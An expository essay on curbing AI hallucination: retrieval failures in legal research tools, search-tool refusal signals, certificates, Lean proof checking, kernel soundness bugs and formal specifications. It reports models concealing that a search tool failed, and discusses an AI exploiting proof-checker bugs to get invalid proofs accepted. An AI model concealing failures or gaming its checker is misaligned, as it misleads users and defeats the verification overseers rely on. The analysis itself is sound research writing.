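Asking a model the same question repeatedly is least useful when it gives the same wrong answer every time. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that their method cannot detect an error the model makes with complete confidence, and Farquhar and colleagues treat confident errors as a separate problem from the one semantic entropy addresses.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied such errors in nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models. They measured the combined probability that a model assigned, at the start of its answer, to all the tokens that could begin the correct one. This probability was at least 20% for 16% of the wrong answers from the smallest models and for 47% of those from the largest Llama model. They conclude that larger models often give a wrong answer even though they have learned the right one.

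That conclusion seems too strong. In about 80% of these cases, the model began with a correct token and then went wrong, as in "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had the economist's name available. The clearer cases, in which the model chose a wrong first token despite giving the right ones substantial probability, made up only 3–10% of wrong answers.

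Sampling repeatedly would help with some of these. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave about 50% of its probability to tokens that could begin that name, but split it between "Saint", "St" and "C". It chose the wrong token "Mos" because that had the highest probability of any single token, at 31%. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning would probably have favoured the correct answer.

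Agreement between runs would be weaker evidence of truth in larger post-trained models, the kind people use. Among the clearer cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 31% in the smallest post-trained Qwen model to 57% in the largest, while in base models it stayed at about 30% regardless of size. Three runs would all choose a token with a probability of 31% about 3% of the time, but one with a probability of 57% about 19% of the time.

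Asking a different model may not expose an error, because models learn from overlapping text and can repeat the same errors, as Copilot and Gemini did with bixonimania.

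## Why retrieval reduces false answers without removing them

A model that has never seen a person's birthday needs a document that gives the date, because it cannot work the date out by checking its own confidence or by answering ten times. Retrieval means fetching documents for the model to answer from. Web search in a chatbot is the most familiar example.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the standard design, known as RAG. Language models store many facts in their parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but they access those facts imprecisely. It is also hard to trace a fact's source or update it. Lewis and Perez therefore gave their models a separate store of text to search. These models had the best results of the time on three sets of factual questions, and they wrote more specific and more factual text than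 a leading model that relied on its parameters alone.

A typical system today works like this:

1. The system decides whether to search and turns the user's question into a query.
2. A search program compares the query with a collection of documents, by matching words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning.
3. The program ranks the results and keeps the top few.
4. The system places passages from those results in the prompt, next to the question.
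5. The model writes an answer, usually with citations.

Retrieved passages change the probabilities of the words the model writes next. With "born 3 July" in the prompt, a good model gives 3 July a probability close to 1, whether or not the passage is about the right person.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both sell legal research tools that use retrieval. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims with 202 legal questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly in advance so that they could not pick questions after seeing the answers.

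Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, including bar exam problems. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or the date, such as questions about overturned cases. The rest asked for simple facts about cases (30) or contained a false premise (22). The researchers typed each question into three commercial tools and graded the responses by hand. They also gave the questions to GPT-4, which answered without any documents.

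They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. For example, the US Constitution does protect a right to same-sex marriage, but a response that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for this is a hallucination, because *Miranda* concerns police questioning. This fits the ordinary definition well enough, since citing a source implies that it supports the sentence. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

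| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the size of the benefit depends on whether we count incomplete responses. Without them, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Direct answers from the last two were not significantly more trustworthy than those from GPT-4, so part of their advantage came from answering fewer questions. GPT-4 was also instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it abstain less.

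Westlaw's high hallucination rate may be partly due to its longer answers, because a single false claim was enough for a whole response to count as a hallucination. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

These figures describe products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose hard questions, so lawyers would not necessarily have seen these error rates in daily work. The grading involved some judgement, and a fourth evaluator who independently marked 48 of the responses agreed with the original verdict 85% of the time. The test was still a fair check on the advertising, because a tool that avoids hallucinations should also avoid them on hard questions.

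The study's account of what went wrong is likely to last longer than its error rates. The tools showed which documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare those with the answers and infer a likely cause. This table gives the share of each tool's hallucinations to which each cause contributed:

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
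| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |

(Some hallucinations had more than one cause. Agreeing with a user's mistake, the remaining category, contributed to 6% at most.)

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw had the same basic design but needed different fixes. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, whereas Westlaw often retrieved relevant documents but generated wrong conclusions from them. These errors contributed to false answers on about 20% of all the questions put to Westlaw.

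### Deciding whether to search

A system can also fail because it doesn't search for documents at all. In early January 2026, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, gave ChatGPT a prompt that *Wired* had recently tried and got a response inconsistent with *Wired*'s. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Users who know that a chatbot can search the web may wrongly assume that it did.

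Even a system that searches may not look for the fact that matters. *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) tested this with requests for recommendations in which a recent event had ruled out the obvious choice. For example, someone planning a trip may not know that a famous museum has temporarily closed. When the request did not mention the event, the systems did up to 27.5 percentage points worse than when the question asked about it directly, even at high reasoning effort. In more than half of the failures, the system had not searched directly for whether the relevant fact had changed.

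This is good evidence that the difficulty often lies in choosing the query, since the same systems could find the changes when asked about them. A search benchmark can therefore be misleading if its questions state exactly what to look for. But Pruthi chose cases where the obvious answer was out of date, so the gap is not an estimate of how often ordinary recommendations go wrong.

### When no document contains the answer

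A search program normally returns its best matches even if none of them answers the question. When a user asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's name resembled the query. The decision was also unpublished, and hardly anyone had cited it.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Selvendran, 2026) studied what happens if the search tool instead reports that it has no answer. The experiment ran each of 557 questions twice on a collection of 21 million passages, once with the passages that answered the question included and once without them.

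When the passages were missing and the tool returned irrelevant text, two Qwen3 models abstained on only 23% of the questions on average. When it returned a one-sentence refusal instead, they abstained on 97%, and wrong answers fell by almost as much as abstentions rose. The same change raised Claude Haiku 4.5's abstention rate from 28% to 57%. An explanation worked better than a bare code, and a mild warning had no effect.

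Search-R1, a model trained to use search, instead ignored the refusal and made up search results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory, and the message raised their abstention by only 2 points. Answering from memory isn't always a mistake, because removing a passage from the collection doesn't remove the fact from the model's parameters, but it would be for an obscure birthday. An instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, raised the two Claude models' abstention by 16 points.

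The main difficulty is knowing when to send the message. In the main experiment, Selvendran had removed the missing answers, so the tool could send the message in exactly those cases. More realistic triggers had to detect missing answers from the search results, and all of them did much worse, including one that used a language model as the judge. A trigger that catches more missing answers also tends to block more questions that the documents do answer. The trade-off between soundness and completeness therefore applies to the search tool as well as to the model.

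A search tool that isn't working at all is easier to detect. OpenAI's Broken Search Tool evaluation gives a model a task that would normally require search when the tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol.

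These are large improvements, but users can't work out from a ratio how often the failure still occurs. A tenfold fall could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage this sort of deception, so users of those products may see fewer failures. The evaluation also measures disclosure rather than truth, and a response could disclose that the model was unable to search but still be false, or omit this and happen to be correct.

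### The wrong document, or an old one

Search programs mostly look for similar text, which can be about a different subject. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. When asked whether the court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss in a plane crash case, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the real issue was negligence. A lawyer would have identified that issue before searching, so in this case good retrieval required some of the reasoning that the documents were supposed to support.

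A document can also be on the right subject but no longer true. Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches from *Arturo D.* as good law and supported this by citing *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned the rule. In another answer, it said that a Missouri law had made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court struck that law down.

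Retrieval by itself does nothing about sources that were false from the start. A search that returned the invented material on bixonimania would have given a model apparent evidence for a disease that doesn't exist. Retrieval may even make matters worse if the model gives the page more weight than it would have given its own guess.

### Misreading the right document

The legal tools often misreported documents in their prompts, although Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for a model to do so. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, but the court had held the opposite. In another, the tool reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second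 Life, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

Both errors concern who said what, and both would be hard to catch by looking for shared words. Such errors are especially hard to catch in court opinions, because judges set out arguments before rejecting them. A lease is usually simpler, though it can state a general rule in one clause and an exception several pages later.

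Magesh and colleagues suggest another cause. A model may have seen far more training text about a general rule than about an exception to it, so it may apply the rule even when the retrieved document sets out the exception.

### What a citation shows

A citation lets the reader check an answer, but the citation itself may be wrong. The cited document might not exist, might not support the sentence, or might support it but no longer be authoritative.

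LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free linked citations guaranteed at most that the linked document existed. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question. They also mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025, so the tool may have broken even this narrow promise. After the test, LexisNexis explained that it had promised hallucination-free links, not perfection, though many lawyers would have expected more from the original slogan.

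The worst errors may have no citation. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without naming the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's system had flagged as bad law. Such a filter would leave the false statement in place while removing the citation that could have alerted readers to the error.

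A program can easily confirm that a link works or that a quotation appears in the cited document, but checking whether a passage supports a paraphrase requires reading the passage. Magesh and colleagues argue that a real but misused case is potentially more dangerous than an invented one because it is harder to spot. A lawyer can discover an invented case with a single search, but would have to read the opinion to catch the mistake about *Robers*, which would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

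### A lease with a missing amendment

Suppose a tenant's folder contains a lease from 2021 and an amendment from 2024. Clause 14 of the lease permits subletting with the landlord's consent. The amendment cancels clause 14 and forbids the tenant to "part with possession" of the flat. The tenant asks whether the lease permits subletting.

A search for "subletting" ranks clause 14 first and may miss the amendment, which never uses the word. If the search misses it, the model answers that the tenant may sublet with the landlord's consent, and cites clause 14. That answer is false, even though the cited clause exists and supports it.

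No test of faithfulness can detect this error, because the evidence is in a document the model was never given. Computer scientists often call an answer "grounded" if it agrees with the retrieved documents. Magesh and colleagues also require the cited source to govern the question, so this answer fails their standard.

If few leases have such an amendment, the overall error rate may not reveal the problem either. A test that used only unamended leases would find no errors of this kind.

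Pruthi's results suggest that having the system search explicitly for changes to clause 14 would be an easy improvement. This should find many amendments that a search for "subletting" would miss, but it cannot find one that exists only on paper in the landlord's office.

The system could instead say that the 2021 lease permits subletting with consent and that a search of this folder found no amendment. This narrower claim is true even if there is an amendment elsewhere, and the tenant can see from it what to ask the landlord. But it is true only if the system actually searched for an amendment, so it matters whether models report that a search has failed.

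### A birthday with and without a record

When the prompt includes the relevant entry from a reliable register of births, the model only has to copy the date to answer the birthday question, so the singleton rate has little bearing on the task.

Errors remain possible at each step. Suppose the search finds the right person's entry 97% of the time, 99.5% of entries are correct, and the model copies the date correctly 99% of the time. If these are independent, the user gets the right date about 95.5% of the time. If the model abstains whenever the search fails, about 1.5% of its responses are false. If it instead takes a date from somebody else's entry, about 4.5% are false. In this example, recognising a failed search prevents more errors than perfect copying would.

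When there is no record of the answer, the model should still say "I don't know", but retrieval can leave the user worse off. A search for a little-known person may return a page about someone with the same name, and the model may report the wrong person's birthday. Repeating the question usually exposes a guess from memory, but a model that reads the same wrong page will probably give the same wrong date every time, with a citation.

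Retrieval therefore turns a fact that the model could not have learned into a reading task, but no theorem establishes how often a model will get that task wrong. Someone has to measure the error rate, preferably on questions that users ask and with some answers deliberately missing from the documents. A conformal method could then turn the labelled results into a bound, as long as new examples resemble the old ones. That assumption can fail even when people's questions stay the same, for example when a court overrules a case or a landlord amends a lease.

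## Certificates and the programs that check them

A model that says 8,051 is composite can support the claim by giving the factorization 8,051 = 83 × 97. The user can then verify the claim with one multiplication, without knowing how often the model is right or whether its sources are up to date. The two factors are a *certificate*, which a program can check without trusting whoever produced it.

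Finding the factors takes more work. Dividing by each prime in turn succeeds on the 23rd attempt. A quicker way is to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A model might also guess. In every case, the checker confirms that both numbers are greater than 1 and that their product is 8,051. (Without the first condition it would accept 1 × 8,051, and every prime would pass as composite.) For a number with several hundred digits, the search for factors can take longer than anyone is prepared to wait, but the multiplication is almost instant.

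This checker is sound, because no prime has two such factors, and complete, because every composite number has them. It can't certify that a number is prime, since failing to find factors doesn't prove primality unless the search was exhaustive. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime also has a short certificate, of a different kind.

### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer argued in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011) that in ordinary software, a complicated program should return a certificate with each answer, and a much simpler program should check it.

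Suppose a program has to divide party guests between two rooms so that nobody shares a room with someone they have quarrelled with. If this is possible, the room list is the certificate. If it is impossible, the program can return a ring containing an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the rooms, which is impossible with an odd number. Every guest list therefore has a certificate, whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

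Mehlhorn and Näher had encountered the problem in LEDA, a library of algorithms they developed. An early version of one of its programs wrongly reported that a certain network could not be drawn without crossing lines. A later version supplied evidence for whichever answer it gave.

A certificate of this kind covers one answer. A sorting program, for example, could return each sorted list with a record of where every item came from, and a checker could confirm that the items are in order and that none is missing. This protects whoever uses that list, but showing that the program sorts every list requires a proof about the code.

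George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) attached such proofs to programs. Suppose a computer receives a program from a stranger and must be sure that it will never read memory belonging to other programs:

1. The owner of the receiving computer publishes the safety rules.
2. The sender supplies the program with a formal proof that it obeys them.
3. The receiving computer works out, from the program itself, exactly what statement needs proving.
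4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this statement, and only then does the program run.

It doesn't matter who wrote the program or how they found the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program is still safe. The third step stops the sender from substituting a valid proof of an easier statement. The same concern arises when a language model supplies the proof.

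### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant applies the same idea to mathematics in general. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone writes a statement in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or a model writes a proof, usually with *tactics*, which are commands that generate detailed steps.
3. Lean translates the statement and the proof into a simpler core language that spells out every step. The translated proof is called a *proof term*.
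4. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, works out what the proof term proves and compares this with the statement. It accepts the theorem only if they match.

Here is a complete Lean theorem showing that 8,051 is composite:

```
theorem composite_8051 : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

The first line is the statement that there are whole numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The second line is the proof, which supplies the two numbers and calls `decide`, a tactic for statements that a calculation can settle. If a model had written 81 instead of 83, the product would have been 7,857, and Lean would have reported an error.

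Most proofs need reasoning as well as calculation. Lean checks the reasoning by treating each statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in ordinary programming, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If someone gives the function a proof of C instead, Lean's kernel rejects the step, just as many programming languages reject an attempt to take the square root of text. The kernel therefore checks a long proof largely by confirming that each function receives the right type of input.

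The kernel checks the proof term that each tactic produces, not the tactic itself, so a bug in a tactic doesn't threaten soundness, as the Lean Language Reference explains. Nor does a mistake by a language model that writes the proof. Lean can also export proof terms to a file for other programs to check. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such programs, describes the task as more than an afternoon's work but within reach of a determined amateur.

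### What happens to a hallucinated proof

A model writing a proof may cite a theorem that doesn't exist or apply a real one where its conditions don't hold. In either case the kernel rejects the proof, so if the checker is sound, a hallucination can leave the user without a proof but can't get a false theorem accepted. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, add that a confused model might occasionally write a valid formal proof by chance. The theorem is then still true, even though the model didn't understand it.

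Lean's guarantee covers only the formal proof. A model may supply a mistaken English explanation alongside correct Lean code, and readers may trust the explanation because of the code.

Le Duc and Liberti's own project shows why an informal check is not enough. One copy of GPT-5 proposed proofs and another criticised them until it accepted them. This produced candidate solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and to almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But Le Duc and Liberti warned readers not to treat any of these proofs as correct yet, because the formalisation and checking were unfinished.

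A sound checker also makes repeated attempts much more useful, because its kernel shows which proofs are valid. Asking a model the same question several times doesn't by itself show which answer is right, if any. If a model finds a valid proof on only 1% of independent attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, which the kernel will identify. Real attempts are not independent, but a sound kernel rejects a mistake even if the model makes it every time, so the mistake only wastes computing time.

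### True statements without a certificate

A sound checker for general mathematics can't be complete. If every true statement of the form "this program never stops" had a certificate, we could find out whether any given program stops by running it while trying every possible string of symbols as a certificate. Eventually, either the program would stop or we would find a certificate showing that it never does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer this question for every program, so some true statements of this form must have no certificate.

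This is a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which applies to any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Adding a truth the system can't prove as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem applies to the enlarged system too.

There is also no general method for deciding whether a given statement has a proof. A program that tries every possible proof will find one if it exists, but otherwise it may search forever.

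Some short theorems must have proofs too long for any computer to store, because no formula can give an upper limit on the length of every provable statement's shortest proof. If one could, a program could try all proofs up to that length and, if none worked, conclude that the statement had no proof. That would be a general method for deciding whether a statement is provable, and no such method can exist.

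A missing certificate is hard to interpret. The statement may be false, unprovable, or provable only at enormous length, or the model may not have been good enough to find a proof. A proof of the negation would show that the statement is false, but the other cases are harder to tell apart.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

Until recently, the practical limit was much tighter than the theoretical ones because people had to write the formal proofs. Mathematicians skip steps that other mathematicians can fill in, but a proof in Lean has to include them all.

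Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap two months later, and the corrected proof appeared in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote a Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. The Lean proof is about 13 million lines long, over five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean.

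Dozens of copies of Claude worked on the proof together. People occasionally suggested priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents made many mistakes. One planned a step around a false claim about modular functions until another agent corrected it, and agents reviewing others' work caught several false statements before anyone tried to prove them. These mistakes don't weaken the final theorem, because Lean has checked all 29,511 intermediate theorems it uses.

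Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, checked the code and confirmed the result in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026). He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was right, so he learned little about Fermat from it. The result mattered to him because it showed that AI can now formalise thousands of pages of difficult mathematics, so machines may soon be able to check new research as it appears.

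The Riemann hypothesis was different because nobody had a proof to translate. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the points where the function equals zero, except the "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. This implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

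On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct.

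Mathematicians accepted a proof of their most famous open problem before anyone could have read it. That was reasonable, but a certificate doesn't explain why a theorem is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a working guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

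These certificates also take much more time and memory to check than a multiplication. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat code. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but the code still took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The guarantees that certificates provide depend on the soundness of the checker. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof of an unproved statement.

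The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. It contained no declared gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

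In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's creator and chief architect, traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but its own bug made it accept a particular sort of invalid expression. The disproof placed such an expression in the part Lean's kernel didn't check. Nanoda's bug had been fixed by then, but the older copy didn't include the fix.

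On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the bug to "prove" any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Someone could exploit it only by writing code that passed a definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error. This is somewhat reassuring for people who write their own proofs, but much less so for anyone who receives a file from an AI system, because the file may contain such code.

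Surprisingly, one proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Strong models had become good at finding such bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a fix for another soundness bug in the kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The fix was released three days before Kumar's disproof.

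An AI system asked for a difficult proof might find it easier to exploit a bug in the proof checker than to prove the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen a system do this without being asked to, but the concern is still sensible because a machine can make so many attempts. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a million bad proofs. Someone who submits ten bad proofs will almost certainly not get one accepted, but a system that submits ten million will get about ten through. A sound checker would accept none, however many the system submitted. With a flawed checker, training that rewards acceptance could also teach a model to look for bad proofs that pass.

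### How much belongs in the kernel

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) blames the design of systems such as Lean. Paulson created Isabelle, another proof assistant, and acknowledges that it has had soundness bugs too. He makes two main criticisms.

One criticism of Lean is that its kernel contains too much. A data structure such as a list or a tree needs rules for building it and reasoning about it. Lean's kernel has these rules built in, and the July bug occurred in a complicated version of them. Isabelle derives them, laboriously, from a few basic principles. Its code for doing so is outside the kernel, so a mistake there should make the construction fail rather than produce a contradiction.

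Paulson also criticizes storing proof terms as wasteful. In a design Robin Milner developed about half a century ago, the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so the system can check each step and then discard it. Paulson compares keeping the proof for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case, the second checker failed too. Paulson knows of no instance in which an independent checker has caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

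In a postmortem published two days later, De Moura addresses some of this without mentioning Paulson. He argues that the kernel must be able to reject a bad proof by itself, in its own process, because an attacker can bypass the rest of Lean by tampering with stored files or memory. Proof terms make this separation possible. He also argues that the second checker, nanoda, still provides protection, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. That partly answers Paulson's last point, although these mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from a false theorem that people had believed.

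Paulson seems right about the size of the kernel and de Moura about proof terms. When a proof comes from an AI system, exporting it as plain data has a great advantage: you can check it on another computer without running any of the system's code. You can also recheck it with kernels written after the proof. None of this requires a large kernel, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler ones.

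### Verified kernels

We can try to prove that a kernel has no bugs instead of waiting for people to find them. In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four additional kernels. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have such proofs. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and the objects of that type as the set's members. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to be a member of a set with no members. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a consistent interpretation of this kind, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`. The kernel is also fast enough to be practical, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

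The most basic remaining assumption is that the set theory used for the interpretation is consistent. No proof can remove this kind of assumption completely, because Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. According to *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with an extra axiom, that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Many mathematicians are comfortable with this assumption.

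Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. This is somewhat circular, because a bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. That seems unlikely to matter in practice, since a faulty proof would have to exploit the bug, and other kernels can also check the proof.

The proof also covers con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiled version, and the compiler may have bugs. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, addresses this risk. It comes with a proof that it follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to make both kernels accept an invalid proof. Users still have to trust their hardware and operating system.

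### Compiling, listing axioms and running a second kernel

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), Buzzard lists four questions to ask when somebody says that Lean has checked a proof. One is whether the formal statement is the intended one, which people have to judge by reading it. The others are whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in the kernel. Programs can do most of the checking for these three, but no single check covers them all.

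Compiling the code makes Lean carry out the proof and pass the result to its kernel. Until it is compiled, a Lean file is only text that resembles a proof, and a language model can easily write such text. Compiling also runs any code the file contains, so Buzzard put the Fermat files in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, before compiling them.

Code can compile and still prove nothing, because Lean lets users add axioms. This file compiles without errors:

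```
axiom anything : False
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := anything.elim
```

The kernel checked this proof correctly, since 2 + 2 = 5 does follow from a contradiction. The command `#print axioms wrong` reveals the problem by listing `anything` among the theorem's assumptions. If a theorem depends on `sorry`, which stands for a missing proof, the command lists it as `sorryAx`. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that the blue ticks beside a proved theorem in Lean's editor appear even if an earlier result it depends on is incomplete. For a sound proof, the command should normally list at most three axioms, all standard parts of Lean's logic.

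Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives a less obvious example. The security company produced a very short "proof" of the theorem that received the blue ticks. The proof used an optional feature that runs compiled code to speed up a calculation and accepts the result without checking it. For one unusual input, a compiled function gave a different result from its logical definition, which was enough to derive a contradiction. The kernel had no bug, but the list of axioms contained a fourth entry, which recorded that the proof relied on the compiler.

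The list of axioms can also change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes rechecking 26 Lean files with a newer release of Lean. Two no longer compiled, and Lean listed an additional standard axiom for eight theorems in the others, although every proof was still valid. A Lean certificate should therefore specify which release it needs.

Listing the axioms a proof uses doesn't help if the kernel has a bug, because a proof that exploits the bug needs no extra axiom. Malicious code can also tamper with Lean while it runs and add a theorem that the kernel never checked. Exporting the proof and checking it with a second kernel guards against both.

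| Problem | Compiling | Listing axioms | Second kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid step in the proof | Catches it | Doesn't help | Catches it |
| Hidden gap or extra axiom | May miss it | Catches it | Catches it if told which axioms to allow |
| Bug in Lean's kernel | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it unless it has a matching weakness |

The last entry depends on how independent the kernels are, just as the value of agreement between runs of a model depends on whether the runs share the same misconceptions. Lean4lean, another of the kernels now supplied with Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its author had modelled that part on the official code. Nanoda was valuable because it was designed separately. The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on invalid proofs that they should reject, and Breitner counts 36 checkers there.

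The Riemann proof went through all of these checks. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and ran Lean's kernel and nanoda without errors. Others ran con-leche and con-ron, and used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

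## Whether the checked statement is the one that was meant

The Riemann proof establishes Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, but someone still has to compare that statement with what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. The formal statement that a certificate proves is its *specification*, and no kernel checks whether the specification matches what the person asking meant.

A reader can compare the specification for "8,051 is composite" with the intended claim in a few seconds, because the specification is one line about two numbers and their product. Other short specifications can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss.

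### Two specifications that look right

Here is Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

On the Xena Project blog, Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem without the conditions that a, b and c are greater than 0. It compiles and looks like the theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

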